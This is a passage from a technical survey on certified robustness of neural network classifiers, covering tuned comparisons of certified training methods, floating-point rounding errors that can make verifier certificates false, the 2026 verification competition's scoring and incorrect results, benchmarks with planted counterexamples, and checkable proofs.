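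Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare Pareto fronts. A method's front contains those of its networks for which no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They search for these networks automatically, varying all the training settings, including the learning rate, the schedules for ε, κ and β, and each method's own parameters. They use a fast incomplete verifier during the search and a complete one for the final results.

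Better tuning often produced networks with higher ordinary and certified accuracy than those published before, including for SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Many earlier comparisons had therefore used poorly tuned methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress in recent years was smaller than claimed, especially for larger ε. They also find that no method is best overall. SABR is generally better when high ordinary accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

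### The accuracy lost

De Palma improved the trade-off further by using a second network as a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture and trains only on attacked images, so it is more accurate but hard to certify. The student trains with CC-IBP and a penalty on the squared difference between its last hidden activations and the teacher's. Like the main loss, this penalty combines an attack with interval bounds to estimate the worst case over S.

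The table shows averages over six training runs for the resulting method, CC-Dist. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The last column is the accuracy of ordinary training in CTBENCH minus CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 9.7 points |
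| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 36.1 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.1 points |

For MTL-IBP in CTBENCH, the corresponding losses are 12.5, 37.0 and 12.0 points. The certified accuracies of the two methods are nearly the same, so the improvement is in ordinary accuracy. Not all of this improvement comes from the teacher, because the training settings also have a large effect. On TinyImageNet, De Palma's own MTL-IBP networks reach 41.20% without a teacher, against 35.97% in CTBENCH. Compared with CC-IBP in the same set-up, the teacher adds 1.1 to 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy and 0.2 to 1.2 points of certified accuracy. The smallest gain in certified accuracy, at 8/255, is within the variation between runs.

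Even a perfect verifier could not raise certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack. Better verification could therefore add at most about 6 points at 2/255 and about 1.4 at 8/255. The trained networks, rather than loose bounds during final verification, account for almost all of the low certified accuracy at 8/255. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this ε. Networks whose output can never change faster than their input, such as SortNet, achieve better results at 8/255.

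## Rounding error and software faults in computed certificates

The soundness proofs for intervals and back-substitution assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round any result that needs more. As a result, the verifier's lower bound L may be slightly too high, and the deployed network (the network as it runs on particular hardware and software) may give slightly different outputs from the function f in the proof.

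### The order of additions

Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1, which normally rounds to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums like these to explain why a deployed network differs from its mathematical description. Every neuron adds up weighted inputs, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware it may even vary between runs. The result also depends on precision. In 32-bit single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

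Rounding errors are usually far smaller than in these examples. A standard result limits the error in a weighted sum of n terms to at most n·ρ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever order the terms are added in. Here ρ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. If a neuron has 500 inputs and the absolute values of its terms add up to 100, the error is at most 0.003 in single precision and 6 × 10⁻¹² in double precision. Later layers can magnify the error, just as they widen intervals.

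Suppose the deployed network's margin can differ from the exact margin by up to 0.003, and the exact minimum m is 0.001. A certificate for f is then correct, but the deployed margin could be as low as −0.002, which would change the predicted class. To cover the deployed network, L has to exceed the largest possible error, not just 0.

### Outward rounding

Outward rounding protects L from the verifier's own rounding errors. In interval arithmetic, the verifier rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1.

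Back-substitution needs the same care at each step:

- **Coefficients.** Each coefficient becomes a narrow interval that contains its exact value. If this interval includes 0, the sign rule can't choose between the lower and upper lines, but the verifier can bound the neuron's contribution with the range of its activation.
- **Bounding lines.** The rounded lines must still enclose the activation function. For l = −1 and u = 2, the chord is 2z/3 + 2/3. If we cut both numbers to 0.666, the line reaches only 1.998 at z = 2 and excludes the true activation, 2. With 0.667 for both, the line is valid.
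- **The final minimum.** The verifier rounds the constant and the minimum over S down.

Storing both ends of each coefficient's interval doubles the memory for coefficients and at least doubles the number of multiplications. Standard GPU matrix routines round to the nearest representable number, so a verifier that runs on a GPU needs either special code or a separate allowance for rounding error. In double precision, the loss of tightness is normally negligible compared with the looseness of the relaxation, but in single precision it can affect whether an output with a small margin is certified.

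### Certificates that fail for the deployed network

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that ignoring rounding can produce false certificates in practice. For an existing trained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers.

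Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds can exclude the deployed network's output if the two add in different orders. If the verifier evaluates the sum above in the second order, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. A deployed network that uses the first order gets 0, which is outside that interval. Szász and colleagues prove that such sums exist for any fixed rounding mode if the deployed network may use any order. DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness.

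Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can't always find the order that gives the lowest result by sorting the terms from largest to smallest, whether by value or by absolute value. They suspect that finding this order is NP-hard in general.

To test existing tools, researchers modified an MNIST classifier so that its predictions changed under a particular precision or order of additions. The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One network's accuracy switched between these figures on a graphics processor when the batch size changed from 1 to 10 images.

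Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten missed the change that depended on precision. Of the three changes that depended on the order of addition, all ten detected the easiest, four detected the middle one, and none detected the hardest. The four were DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them. The researchers attribute these four successes to luck, since the methods do not guarantee them. The hardest change did not appear in any of the eight environments in which they ran the networks, although other orders of addition would trigger it.

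Such networks are built deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often certificates fail for ordinary ones. The result matters most when a network comes from an untrusted source. Rounding can also affect unmodified networks, as Jia and Rinard's counterexamples show.

If the deployed network always uses the same order, precision and rounding, interval propagation that follows them exactly is sound. Otherwise, a verifier can add an error allowance that holds for every order. For the three-term sum, this allowance is about 4, and the resulting interval [−3, 5] covers both results. The interval is so wide because the terms are much larger than their sum. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, such as those from multiplying spectral norms.

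Another approach is to analyse the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but also reported 69 violations that did not exist. ESBMC's best configuration gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 tasks. PeSCo produced 27 false proofs in one configuration. The verifier therefore still needs to be checked, even when the program is modelled more faithfully.

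### Developers' claims about rounding

The developers of DeepPoly and DeepZ claim that their tools are sound under floating-point arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues point out that this claim covers only the exact function f. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that Luna's guarantees hold only up to rounding error, and write that the same is true of existing state-of-the-art tools. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit precision. Using 64-bit precision makes the rounding errors much smaller, but doesn't by itself give a proven limit on them.

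Of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition, only the one for PyRAT claims floating-point soundness, and it limits the claim to CPUs. The 2025 description did not have this limit, but PyRAT competed that year on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 its developers chose a machine with one, so the claim may not cover all of its competition results.

### Scoring and validation in the 2026 competition

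Programming errors can also make a certificate false, and their effects can be much larger than those of rounding errors. One way to find them is to run several tools on the same problems and investigate disagreements, as the annual verification competition does.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so giving an uncertain answer gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 93.75%. But a false proof is penalized only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

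Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem. In the small network, for example, s never exceeds 2.0001 on the square. An input tolerance of 0.0001 would allow x1 = 1.0001, where s can be 2.0002, so the same property could have both a correct proof and an accepted "counterexample".

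In 2026, the input therefore had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the outputs. If the outputs met the conditions for a violation only within 0.0001, they classed the answer separately as "correct with tolerance". Such an answer brought no penalty, but it could not prove another tool wrong. (Ladner and colleagues write that these answers received full points, but also that only exact counterexamples received the regular score.)

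This makes the results reproducible, but the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. A counterexample very close to the limit could still be valid in one environment and invalid in another.

The table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classification |
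| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | encoded satisfiability problems |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | encoded satisfiability problems |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 | none |

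Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

A low count of incorrect results doesn't establish soundness either. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

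Comparing tools is also less informative when they share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA, so a fault in that library could give all three the same wrong answer.

### Planted counterexamples and sampled runs

Benchmarks with known answers can reveal a false proof even if every tool gives the same result. Edoardo Manino built one such benchmark, the encoded satisfiability problems, from 50 formulas known to have a solution and 50 known to have none.

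*SoundnessBench* (2024) instead plants counterexamples in trained networks. The networks are trained to misclassify chosen inputs but classify most others correctly and robustly, so that standard attacks are unlikely to find the errors. If a verifier reports a successful proof, the planted input shows that the result is false. The original benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples, which can be kept secret from tool developers.

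The 2026 competition used a version with two networks and 60 instances, some of which contained planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. CORA found none but gave no incorrect answers on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, received its only penalty here.

ACT also compares sampled runs of the network with the verifier's computed bounds. Any value outside its bounds reveals an error, even if the final answer is right. In the small network, a faulty verifier might use the lower lines with α = 0 when it should use the upper ones, and so claim that 2.5 − s is always at least 2.5, which is false for three quarters of all inputs. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If a fault gave an upper bound of 1.9 on s, only about 2.6% of inputs would reveal it, and in a network with thousands of input variables the share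 could be far smaller. ACT's ten incorrect results show that the check misses some errors.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier reports that none exists, it normally provides no evidence. It can provide evidence by recording the steps of its proof for a separate, simpler program to check.

For the limit on s, the proof could list the three cases from branch and bound. For the case z1 ≤ 0, it would record that a1 = 0 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Since z2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, it follows that s ≤ 2. The checker confirms each step, including the hidden bounds behind the chord, and confirms that the three cases cover the whole square. It can calculate with exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result. It doesn't have to search for the best slopes, multipliers or splits, because the proof contains them. Users then no longer have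 to trust the verifier's much larger code, but they still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network and property.

The main drawback is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of cases. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. A proof about f in exact arithmetic would still have to allow for rounding to cover the deployed network.
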